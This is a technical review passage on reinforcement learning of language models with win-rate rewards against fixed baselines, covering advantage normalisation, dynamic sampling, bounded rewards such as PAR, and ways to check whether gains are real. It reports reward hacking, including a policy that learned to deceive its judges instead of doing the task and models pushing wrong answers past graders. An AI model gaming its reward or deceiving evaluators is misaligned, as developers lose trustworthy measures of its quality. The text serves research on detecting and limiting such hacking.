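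One alternative is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* does this when training its judge. Its reward includes a term for how well the judge's scores are calibrated, so samples that pick the same winner still earn slightly different rewards, and dividing would amplify these differences. With a hard reward, seven wins and one loss get advantages of +0.125 and −0.875 without the division. The loss still has the largest advantage in magnitude, but it is 1.75 times as large as an advantage in an evenly split group, instead of 2.65 times.

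PPO compares each reward with the critic's prediction instead of normalising rewards within a group, so an answer that earns 0.98 when the critic predicted 0.97 gets an advantage of roughly 0.01. Xu and colleagues point out that this gives prompts the policy already wins less influence than closely contested ones, which they regard as protection against reward hacking. GRPO removes this weighting because it scales advantages to the same overall size in every group whose rewards aren't all equal.

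Many PPO implementations standardise advantages over the whole batch, which preserves the relative weight of each prompt. This matters most while the outcome on some prompts is still uncertain. Once the policy almost always wins on nearly every prompt, standardising also enlarges small differences and the noise in them. PPO with a hard reward of 0 or 1 is also vulnerable to wins that are wrongly scored as losses. If the critic predicts 0.95, a win gets an advantage of about +0.05, while a loss, even a mistaken one, gets about −0.95.

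### Discarding uniform groups

A developer can replace uniform groups with newly sampled ones before the update. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this method, called dynamic sampling, for maths problems with checkable answers. The algorithm samples and grades a group of answers for each prompt, discards the prompt if all are correct or all are wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. As training progressed, the policy got every sampled answer right on a growing share of prompts, so without the filter each batch would have contained fewer useful prompts over time. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

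The filter can act only after the policy has written the answers and the judge has compared them, so a discarded group requires as many answers and judge calls as a useful one. If a share u of groups is uniform, the developer must sample 1 / (1 − u) groups on average to get a usable one. With groups of eight, that is 1.2 groups at a win rate of 80 percent, 3 at 95 percent and 13 at 99 percent. Thirteen groups require 104 answers and at least as many judge calls. According to *DAPO*, the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long answers often determine how long generation takes. The developer must still pay for the extra judge calls.

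Jia and colleagues ran into this problem when they used dynamic sampling to train their judge. Late in training, the filter discarded over 95 percent of the data, so they had to sample more than 20 groups for each one they kept. Training became so slow that they stopped it before the judge's test accuracy had clearly levelled off.

With an unreliable judge, the filter can also make the training data worse. If the policy always wins and the judge makes 5 percent random errors, about a third of the groups in an ordinary batch contain a false loss. After filtering, every group does, so every prompt produces a gradient, but those gradients come only from the judge's errors. This makes dynamic sampling riskier with a judge than with maths problems, where a program can usually check the answer reliably.

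Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that discarding prompts whose answers all get the same reward loses useful prompts, because many of these groups are uniform only by chance. On a set of maths problems, the share of problems with only correct answers fell from 35.3 percent with 4 answers each to 10.2 percent with 256. They therefore sample more answers where the signal is scarce, concentrating on prompts the policy rarely solves. This is less promising for prompts the policy nearly always wins. At a true win rate of 99 percent, finding one real loss takes 100 answers on average, and a judge with a 5 percent error rate would record about five false losses among them.

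### What to log during training

A developer should log the win rate for each prompt as well as overall, because the overall rate is not enough to recognise saturation. A single group of eight gives only a rough estimate, since a policy with a true win rate of 69 percent will win all eight comparisons about 5 percent of the time. Xiong and colleagues keep running counts of attempts and successes for every prompt and gradually discount older results, because the policy keeps changing. The same counts would show how many prompts have passed a win rate of, say, 95 percent. If the judge scores several criteria, the developer should keep a separate record for each.

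For a hard reward, the share of uniform groups directly measures how much of the batch is wasted. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the complementary measure, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. The developer should count groups where every answer wins separately from groups where every answer loses, because they need opposite changes to the baseline. If the developer uses dynamic sampling, the count has to include the discarded groups, or the log will always show a batch with no uniform groups.

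Soft rewards are almost never exactly equal, so the spread within groups is more informative. The developer should record the standard deviation of the raw rewards in each group, before normalisation, and compare it with how much the judge's scores vary when it assesses the same answer several times. If the two are similar, the advantages mostly reflect noise in the judge. If the judge returns the same probability every time, the developer can instead test it by swapping the order of the answers or rewording the instructions. Plotting log-odds alongside probabilities also helps, because 0.990 and 0.999 look almost the same on a probability chart but differ by 2.3 in log-odds.

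The developer should regularly send a few hundred comparisons to the judge twice and record how often the verdicts disagree. If the judge makes random errors at rate e, two verdicts on the same pair disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 9.5 percent for an error rate of 5 percent. Random error could therefore explain every recorded loss in a run with a 95 percent win rate and 9.5 percent disagreement. More verdicts per comparison would reduce this error, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports higher accuracy when its judge scores each answer five times. Repetition does not reveal systematic errors, though, because the judge makes them every time. Someone has to read the answers to find those, starting with any answer that lost when the rest of its group won. These losses have the largest effect on the policy and, late in training, are especially likely to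 be mistakes.

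## Keeping the baseline fixed: saturation as a brake on reward hacking

Some researchers regard saturation as an advantage of a fixed baseline, because it removes most of the reward for exploiting the judge's flaws. Reward models are least reliable on answers that score far above those in their training data, and an unbounded scalar reward pushes the policy towards such answers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the policy's true quality first rose and then fell as it drifted from its starting point, even though the reward model's scores kept improving. The position of the peak depends on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and the strength of the KL penalty.

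Xu and colleagues argue that a win-rate reward effectively weights prompts, so PPO trains less on those the policy already wins and more on closely contested ones. The policy therefore trains less where further gains in score are more likely to come from the judge's errors.

Xu and colleagues also show that smaller advantages limit how far one update can move the policy:

KL divergence caused by one update ≲ ½ α² × E[A²] × (Tr F)²

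Here α is the step size, A is the advantage, and Tr F is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to small parameter changes. Halving every advantage cuts this limit to a quarter. The limit applies to a single update, not a whole run, and it does not shrink if the implementation standardises advantages over the batch.

### How strongly each reward favours extreme scores

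Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat ordinary RLHF and win-rate training as two cases of one objective, ΨPO. With a single baseline answer b, the policy maximises

E[Ψ(P(y beats b | x))] − τ × KL(policy, KL reference model)

where Ψ is any function that never decreases and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is ordinary RLHF. If Ψ leaves the probability p unchanged, it is the win-rate reward. In both cases, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's probability under the KL reference model by exp(Ψ(p) / τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

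Suppose one answer beats the baseline 95 percent of the time and another 99 percent, with τ = 0.1. The win-rate reward favours the second answer by a factor of exp((0.99 − 0.95) / 0.1), or about 1.5. The log-odds differ by 1.65, so ordinary RLHF favours it by a factor of exp(16.5), or about 15 million. A reward model can easily get the difference between 95 and 99 percent wrong, and under the log-odds objective that error would almost entirely determine which answer the policy gives.

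The contrast is greatest when one answer always wins. Its log-odds of winning are infinite, so no KL penalty, however large, stops the policy from abandoning the losing answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that this can happen by chance in a small dataset, where an answer that people prefer 80 percent of the time may win every recorded comparison. Ordinary RLHF is usually less extreme because a trained reward model doesn't fit such data perfectly and gives finite scores.

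However, a bounded reward keeps the policy close to the reference model only if the KL penalty is strong enough. At the weight of 0.001 used in Pairwise-RL and Writing-RL, the win-rate reward would favour the 99 percent answer by a factor of exp(40), or more than 10¹⁷. A policy trained to its optimum would then be nearly as extreme as one trained on the log-odds objective. At such weights, protection against reward hacking has to come from slower learning on saturated prompts and stopping well before the optimum.

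### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a reward between these two. They wanted the trained policy to write what the starting policy would write if someone kept only its good answers, where "good" means preferred to a baseline answer. The reward that achieves this under a KL penalty is the logarithm of the win probability:

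u(x, y) = log σ(s(x, y) − s(x, b))

The three rewards treat winning and losing answers differently. In this table, p is the win probability, and the last two columns give the factor by which the best policy favours the better of two answers when τ = 0.1.

| Reward | Slope per unit of lead | 99% against 95% | 5% against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 15 million | 15 million |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 1.5 | 10 million |
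| Probability | p(1 − p) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The log-sigmoid transform flattens the reward only for answers that win. An answer that nearly always loses still gains almost as much reward from a small improvement as it would under the raw score. This could help when the baseline is very strong, because an ordinary win probability is then nearly flat at the start of training.

For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set each prompt's baseline score at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, rather than using one stored answer. If the baseline score is too low, the reward flattens while answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transform has almost no effect. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as baseline answers.

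Training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several KL weights made it possible to compare policies that had drifted equally far from the starting model. At every distance, two evaluators not used in training favoured the policies trained on the transformed reward. At roughly equal drift, the transformed reward led to fewer answers with very high or very low scores than the raw reward did. It also led to less reliance on two shortcuts learned under the raw reward: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Slower drift cannot explain these results, because the policies compared had drifted about equally far.

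Both parts of the transform were necessary. Subtracting the baseline score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction made the policy worse. A scalar score has no fixed zero point across prompts, so without a baseline the reward flattens at an arbitrary level of quality.

The transform also shifts effort between criteria. Suppose one answer beats its baselines with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Adding the log-odds ranks the two answers equally. Adding the log-probabilities favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 at a KL weight of 1, because an excellent score on one criterion no longer makes up for a mediocre score on the other.

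### Pairwise-RL against ordinary PPO

Xu and colleagues' largest experiment is consistent with their weighting argument but can't confirm it. On the 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. The largest gains were in language tasks (from 45.2 to 48.2), long texts (70.6 to 73.1) and reasoning (48.7 to 51.1), while science and mathematics fell slightly. Results on public benchmarks were also mixed. The score rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

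Xu and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains mainly to less reward hacking, and the gains in instruction following and language to a more accurate judge. The experiment cannot separate these causes because several things changed at once. Pairwise-RL used a judge that compares two answers. In a test on smaller models, this kind of judge agreed with human labels 69.5 percent of the time on familiar data, compared with 65.8 percent for a scalar model. Pairwise-RL's critic could also see the baseline answer. Final benchmark scores also do not directly measure reward hacking. Isolating the effect of the bounded reward would require using the same scalar reward model in both arms and passing its score differences through the logistic function in only one.

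### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, make this comparison. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), computes

r(x, y) = σ(s(x, y) − s(x, b))

This is the soft win-rate reward computed from a scalar reward model. The baseline answers are samples from the starting policy. Fu and colleagues average the reward over ten baseline answers by default, though using just one worked about as well.

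PAR is designed so that the reward is bounded and rises quickly at first, then levels off gradually. The bound is meant to help PPO's critic, which has to predict the reward and struggles when rewards are very large. The quick initial rise makes the policy learn fastest at low scores, where Fu and colleagues found training safer. The policy begins as a copy of the model that wrote the baseline answers, so its average lead over those answers starts near zero, where the logistic function is steepest.

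Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that the critic predicts, is at most 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to be useful. But the preference reward arrives only once, at the end of the answer, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25. The KL penalty adds some variance of its own.

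Their experiments support the first rule more clearly than the second. Capping the raw reward or raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the policy's scores from the reward model but raised its win rate according to a separate judge. To test the second rule, they used a function that stays low for longer and then rises abruptly. With this function, the policy improved slowly at first and began reward hacking later in the run.

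In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Google's Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The reward model agreed with the preference labels about 70 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, with a correction for length. It also graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, on a scale from 0 to 10.

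| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.10% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.00% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid transform | 47.56% | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 66.98% | 4.88 |
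| PAR | 70.81% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward ruined the policy. One policy trained this way was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. Another was asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, and it described Caribbean beaches at length but gave no prices.

Min-max scaling, which rescales rewards using the lowest and highest scores seen so far, came within four points of PAR. Its reward rises in a straight line instead of leveling off gradually, so most of the improvement over the raw score did not require PAR's curve. The curve seems to matter more in longer runs. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high with PAR.

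The clipped reward shows that an upper limit alone isn't enough. Its limits follow the running mean, so the score needed for the maximum reward rises with the policy's scores. PAR's baseline scores stay fixed, so an answer that clearly beats them can earn little more reward, even if the policy's average rises. This suggests that the fixed reference point matters, although clipping and PAR also differ in other ways.

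The poor result for the log-sigmoid transform conflicts with the positive findings of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. Fu and colleagues compared all the methods after one training pass, whereas Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies at similar distances from the starting model. The transform also has no lower limit, so answers that lose badly can still produce large negative rewards that are hard for the critic to predict. The MT-Bench score is slightly above the starting model's, so the result is less damaging than the AlpacaEval figure suggests.

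The gap between 0.10 and 70.81 percent overstates what PAR offers someone who monitors a run. Both figures come from the end of a full pass through the data, by which time the raw-reward policy had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so stopping at the wrong moment does less harm.

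### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on another dialogue dataset with four models, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, the raw reward eventually reduced the win rates of Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with Gemma2-9B's falling to zero. PAR prevented these failures. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward, and PAR made little difference.

The experiments also included advantage actor–critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm that has a critic but lacks PPO's limit on update size. With the raw reward, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 40 percent, while PAR kept it near 74 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, neither reward caused a collapse.

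PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. Both Gemma models were fairly stable with either reward, and Qwen3-4B finished with a slightly higher win rate using the raw reward, at 84 percent compared with 81 percent using PAR. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68 to 52 percent while the reward model's scores kept rising. It also fell with PAR, but finished near 62 percent.

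Fu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Another explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small reward differences on prompts the policy already wins. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) demonstrates this problem in language-model agents trained with GRPO. An additional reward with a bounded total still produced advantages of 5 to 9 in magnitude and could dominate the update.

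After the division, PAR no longer reduces the influence of a whole prompt, but it still limits the influence of an extreme score within a group. Suppose four answers lead the baseline by 1, 2, 3 and 8 points. With raw scores, the last answer gets an advantage of 1.67, by far the largest in magnitude. With PAR, the rewards are 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and nearly 1, and the last answer's advantage falls to 1.07. The weakest answer now has the largest advantage in magnitude, at −1.57.

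Running PAR without the division, as in the variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calls Dr.GRPO, would help separate the two explanations. If PAR then helped much more, the critic could not fully explain PAR's smaller effect under GRPO. A developer who uses GRPO and wants saturation to act as a brake across prompts should probably drop the division.

DPO trains directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a win rate of about 74 percent, well above either GRPO run. PAR's success therefore does not show that reinforcement learning was the best choice for these dialogue datasets.

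A small human check supports the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano. Two members of the team labelled 200 comparisons between PAR-trained policies and baseline answers. Their labels gave the policies win rates of 70.0 and 71.5 percent, compared with 68.5 percent from GPT-5-nano. They agreed with each other on 78 percent of the examples and with GPT-5-nano on about 75 percent. All the examples came from PAR runs with Gemma2-2B, so the check does not independently confirm PAR's advantage over the raw reward.

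### What a bounded reward leaves uncorrected

A bounded reward limits how much an answer can gain from a reward model's mistake, but does not correct the mistake. Suppose the reward model adds two points to any answer that uses a certain style. On a prompt where the policy leads the baseline by three points, adopting the style raises the win probability from 0.95 to 0.99. On an evenly matched prompt, it raises it from 0.50 to 0.88. Saturation therefore has little effect on the evenly matched prompts that dominate early training, and a policy that learns the style there may use it everywhere.

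False wins also reduce the reward for real improvement, because saturation slows learning whether or not an answer deserved to win. Once the style has raised the win probability to 0.88, the slope of the reward is only 42 percent of its value at an even match. The policy then has less to gain from writing better answers, even though its answers have not improved.

The reward may also level off too late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's win probabilities matched the separate judge's verdicts fairly well until they exceeded about 0.8. At 0.8, the slope of PAR's reward is still 64 percent of its maximum, and it falls to a tenth only at a win probability of about 0.97. A steeper function would level off sooner, but small errors near an even match would then change the reward more. Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the reward should rise and level off.

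None of these experiments compares keeping a baseline answer with replacing it during training. Fu and colleagues and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues mainly compare bounded or partly bounded rewards with unbounded ones, while Xu and colleagues also change the judge and critic. A win probability against a newer, stronger baseline is bounded too, but replacing the baseline would move the steepest part of the reward to higher scores. If the reward model is unreliable there, this would weaken the brake on reward hacking. Replacement would be less risky with a judge that remains accurate on better answers, so the case for keeping the old baseline depends on how accurately the judge scores the policy's current answers.

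### Stopping when the reward levels off

Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training when the reward plateaus. In their experiments, the policy still had a high win rate when the reward began to level off. Developers already log the reward, so this requires no extra measurement. PAR also makes the exact stopping point less critical, since its win rate on Gemma2-2B stayed high through a second pass over the data.

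The rule can lead a developer to stop too late. In the Llama 3.1 8B run with GRPO, the reward model's scores kept rising while the win rate fell, even with PAR. Anyone waiting for those scores to level off would have kept training a policy that was getting worse. The bounded reward, by contrast, can look flat while the policy is still changing. Increasing the average lead from 4 to 8 points raises a typical reward only from 0.982 to 0.9997. If the raw scores or the log-odds keep climbing after the bounded reward has levelled off, the policy is still moving towards extreme scores.

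A plateau can also come too early. A policy soon beats a weak baseline almost every time, even if its answers could still improve a lot. A falling learning rate can flatten the curve at any win rate, and the curve can also stay flat because the policy almost never beats the baseline. The average may also stay level because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. A plateau at a win rate of 40 percent therefore calls for a different response from one at 95 percent, and the win rates for individual prompts help identify the cause.

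When the reward plateaus, pausing to test the policy is safer than assuming training is complete. The developer can save that checkpoint and compare it with a few earlier ones, using a judge and baseline answers not used in training. If an earlier checkpoint wins, the reward curve levelled off too late to be a good stopping signal. If the latest one wins clearly, the policy was probably still improving, and the developer can train for a short interval and test again.

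## Checking whether the policy improved or only learned to beat one baseline

A policy that wins 95 percent of its comparisons may write better answers. It may also have learned to produce what the judge mistakes for quality, or to exploit the particular weaknesses of the baseline answers. A developer can't tell which from the training log, because every win rate in it comes from the same judge and the same baseline. The developer has to change the judge and the baseline one at a time and see whether the win rate holds.

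### Three explanations of a high win rate

A policy exploits the judge when it wins with features that a careful reader wouldn't value, such as confident claims that are false. It exploits the baseline when it wins mainly by avoiding weaknesses specific to the baseline answers. If those answers rarely include examples, a policy that adds one to every answer will win often, and human readers may well agree with the judge. The improvement is real, but it helps little against answers that already contain examples.

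The policy never sees the baseline answers, so in a single pass through the prompts it can learn only what those answers tend to have in common, such as length, tone and usual omissions. If training repeats the same prompts, the policy can also learn which answer wins on a particular prompt. Baseline answers from one model probably leave more to exploit than a mixture from several models, because answers from one model share more habits.

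The table shows what each explanation would produce if it were the only one at work.

| Test | Better answers | Judge exploited | Baseline exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out baseline, same judge | Win rate holds | Usually holds | Falls |
| Same baseline, second judge | Holds | Falls, unless the judges share the flaw | Holds |
| People compare with the same baseline | Holds | Falls | Often holds |
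| People compare with a held-out baseline | Holds | Falls | Falls |
| Correction for length | Mostly holds | Falls if the judge overrates length | Falls if the baseline answers are too short |

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It is usually computed by regressing the verdicts on the difference in length. This correction can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained a policy with the log-sigmoid transform, and its answers were 73 percent longer than the starting model's. The correction lowered its win rate from 53.8 percent to 47.6 percent. With min-max scaling, the answers were 29 percent longer and the correction lowered the win rate by four points.

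Length control can also remove a real gain, since some questions need a longer answer than the baseline gave. A large correction is therefore a reason to read the answers, but it doesn't prove that the policy is padding them.

Fu and colleagues changed the judge for these tests but took the baseline answers from the same source. Their results are therefore good evidence about whether the policy exploited the training reward model, but not about whether it exploited the baseline.

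### Testing against a second baseline

Suppose a policy trained against baseline A beats it 95 percent of the time on 500 new prompts. Baseline B comes from another model, took no part in training, and is evenly matched with A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up:

log-odds(policy beats B) = log-odds(policy beats A) + log-odds(A beats B)

The log-odds of 95 percent are 2.94 and those of an even match are 0, so the policy should also beat B 95 percent of the time. Suppose it wins only 70 percent, which is log-odds of 0.85. With 500 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from 66 to 74 percent. Even if all three win rates are estimates from 500 prompts each, the gap between prediction and result is more than eight standard errors. Either much of the gain is specific to A, or the Bradley–Terry assumption has failed for some other reason.

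Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the assumption on AlpacaEval, which compares every model with a fixed GPT-4 Turbo baseline. They took sets of three models and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent, for example preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were inconsistent on 4 to 8 percent of prompts, most often when the three models were closely matched. Those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo were inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent.

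Averaging over prompts hid most of these inconsistencies. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no circle in the overall win rates among 20 models when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Smaller departures from the predictions remained, and the ranking still depended on the baseline. A complete reversal between ordinary models would therefore be surprising. A shortfall like the one in the example is harder to interpret, because the study did not cover models trained to beat the baseline.

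Win rates can also depart from the formula without any overfitting, and a developer should rule out this explanation first. The formula applies to a single prompt, and averaging over prompts can break it even when the assumption holds exactly on each one. Suppose A beats B 95 percent of the time on half the prompts and 5 percent on the other half, so they are level overall. If the policy beats A 95 percent of the time on every prompt, it will beat B 99.7 percent of the time on the first half and 50 percent on the second. Its overall win rate against B will be 75 percent without any overfitting, because B usually beats A on the second half.

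Applying the formula to each prompt and averaging the predictions avoids this problem, but it needs a soft judge or many verdicts per prompt. A simpler check is to compare A with B directly and keep only the prompts on which the judge has no clear preference, meaning it declares a tie or switches its choice when the order is reversed. The policy should do about equally well against both answers on those prompts. If it wins far more often against A, the gain probably depends on something peculiar to A.

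### Frozen opponents in Go and other games

Go provides clear evidence that a policy can overfit to a frozen opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first program won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. They added a rule to KataGo that prevented early passes. The patched version was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it, but the first program lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version.

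Those results closely match the worked example, with two evenly matched opponents and a win rate that falls from nearly 100 percent to zero. A second program shows that the choice of held-out opponent matters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it against the patched KataGo, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo then failed to defend. With KataGo searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, this program won 95.7 percent of games against the patched version and 97.3 percent against the original. Testing on only these two versions would have suggested a general gain in strength. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games, and it lost to human amateurs.

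A held-out baseline from the same model family as the training baseline could mislead a developer in the same way. Sampling new answers from the model that wrote the old ones tests whether the policy has memorised particular prompts, but the new answers will share most of that model's habits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three ways to remove the weakness from KataGo: training on positions that showed the attack, nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender, and a different network architecture. None withstood newly trained attackers. After the nine rounds, the defended program usually beat the attackers from those rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games against it at a moderate level of search. Resistance to known attacks poorly predicted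 resistance to a new one, which is also a reason to renew the tests for a language model.

*SPIRAL* (Bo Liu, Simon Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared training language models against fixed opponents with training them by self-play, using tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. Against a fixed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the trained model's win rate rose from 0 percent at step 16 to 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384. The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Models trained against fixed opponents gained less on separate reasoning benchmarks than those trained by self-play.

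*SPIRAL* interprets the rising win rate as a sign of exploitation. The win rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a model that was really improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a self-play win rate stays near 50 percent whether or not the model improves. The smaller benchmark gains are stronger evidence, but they could have another cause, such as too few wins early in training, when the model lost every game against Gemini.

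The Go experiments apply only partly to judged answers. KataGo responds to each move, so an opponent can provoke it into a blunder. A stored baseline answer is fixed before the policy writes anything, so the policy cannot make it worse. The judge does react to what the policy writes, so the experiments may be a better analogy for exploiting a judge than for exploiting a baseline. For baselines, they support the more modest conclusion that a win rate against one frozen opponent can be a very poor measure of general strength.

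A direct test would be to train one policy against baseline A and another against baseline B, using the same prompts and judge, and then compare both policies against both baselines. If each policy did relatively better against the baseline it was trained on, that would show overfitting, even if A and B differed in strength. A literature search found no such test on judged answers, so how much policies overfit to stored answers in practice is unknown. The fall from 95 to 70 percent in the example illustrates the arithmetic and may not be typical.

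### When a second judge makes the same mistake

A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Gemma model trained on grade-school maths problems with its own verdicts as the reward. In one run, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 65 to 81 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24 percent. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen judge that wasn't used in training rose from 35 to 62 percent over the same run. This share rose by a similar amount in one of the other two runs the Qwen judge checked, and fell slightly in the third.

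Changing both the judge and the baseline may not reveal that a policy has only learned to deceive judges. Yixin Liu, Yue Yu and colleagues at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a small judge that reasons before it scores (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy won about 90 percent of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and ranked above much stronger models. The team then read the answers and found that the policy was deceiving the judges instead of doing the task.

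That policy would have passed the held-out baseline and second-judge tests in the table above. A person reading a few dozen of its answers would have exposed it, so human comparison is the one test a developer should not skip, even if it has to be small.

People also tend to be more cautious than automatic judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison between a trained policy and its base model. Four language-model judges gave the policy between 56.7 and 62.0 percent wins. By majority vote, human annotators gave it 50.7 percent wins and 8.7 percent losses, and called the rest ties. Both kinds of judge agreed that the policy had improved, although the annotators were not experts and the sample was small. Comparisons of such figures need to treat ties the same way, because counting each tie as half a win raises the human result from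 50.7 to 71 percent.

### What a saturated baseline can still measure

Comparing the policy with a baseline it nearly always beats is also a poor way to measure improvement. The table gives the precision of a win rate measured on 500 prompts, with one win-or-loss verdict per prompt.

| Measured win rate | 95 percent interval | Width of the interval in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.6–54.4% | 0.35 |
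| 80% | 76.5–83.5% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 87.4–92.6% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 93.1–96.9% | 0.85 |

In percentage points, the confidence interval is narrower at a win rate of 95 percent than at 50 percent, so the higher result looks more precise. In log-odds, which track the policy's lead over the baseline, the interval at 95 percent is more than twice as wide as the one at 50 percent. At a 95 percent win rate, it would take about 2,600 prompts to match the log-odds precision of an even comparison.

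In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of baseline affects a whole leaderboard. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, about 866,000 verdicts in total, and used the resulting ranking as the standard. They then ranked the models using each one in turn as the only baseline, and measured agreement with the standard by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

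Baselines from the middle of the ranking worked best. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline gave a correlation of 0.957. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, gave the lowest correlation at 0.818, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, gave 0.827. The same pattern appeared with the other judges and on AlpacaEval. The baseline also affected agreement with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, that agreement ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the baseline to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B.

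The very strong and very weak models make poor baselines because most of their comparisons have the same outcome. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so using it as the baseline on those prompts did not help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models receive different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45 percent of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, and 61 percent with o3 Mini, the highest share among the 22 models.

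Choosing the baseline mattered about as much as choosing the judge. When the judges compared every pair of models, the best judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.514 and the worst judge's at 0.333, a difference of 0.181. Changing only the baseline produced differences of 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. Choosing a baseline, rather than keeping the default, therefore probably deserves as much care as choosing a judge.

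The same reasoning applies to two checkpoints from one training run. If each beats the baseline with probability p, and their verdicts are independent, the verdicts differ on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of prompts. That is half the prompts at a 50 percent win rate and 9.5 percent of them at a 95 percent win rate.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a comparison needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the better model wins 55 percent of the informative prompts, the test needs 617 of them. Allowing for uninformative prompts raises the total to 1,012 with the best baseline and 1,372 with o3 as the baseline, both more than the benchmark contains. If the better model wins 60 percent, 153 informative prompts are enough.

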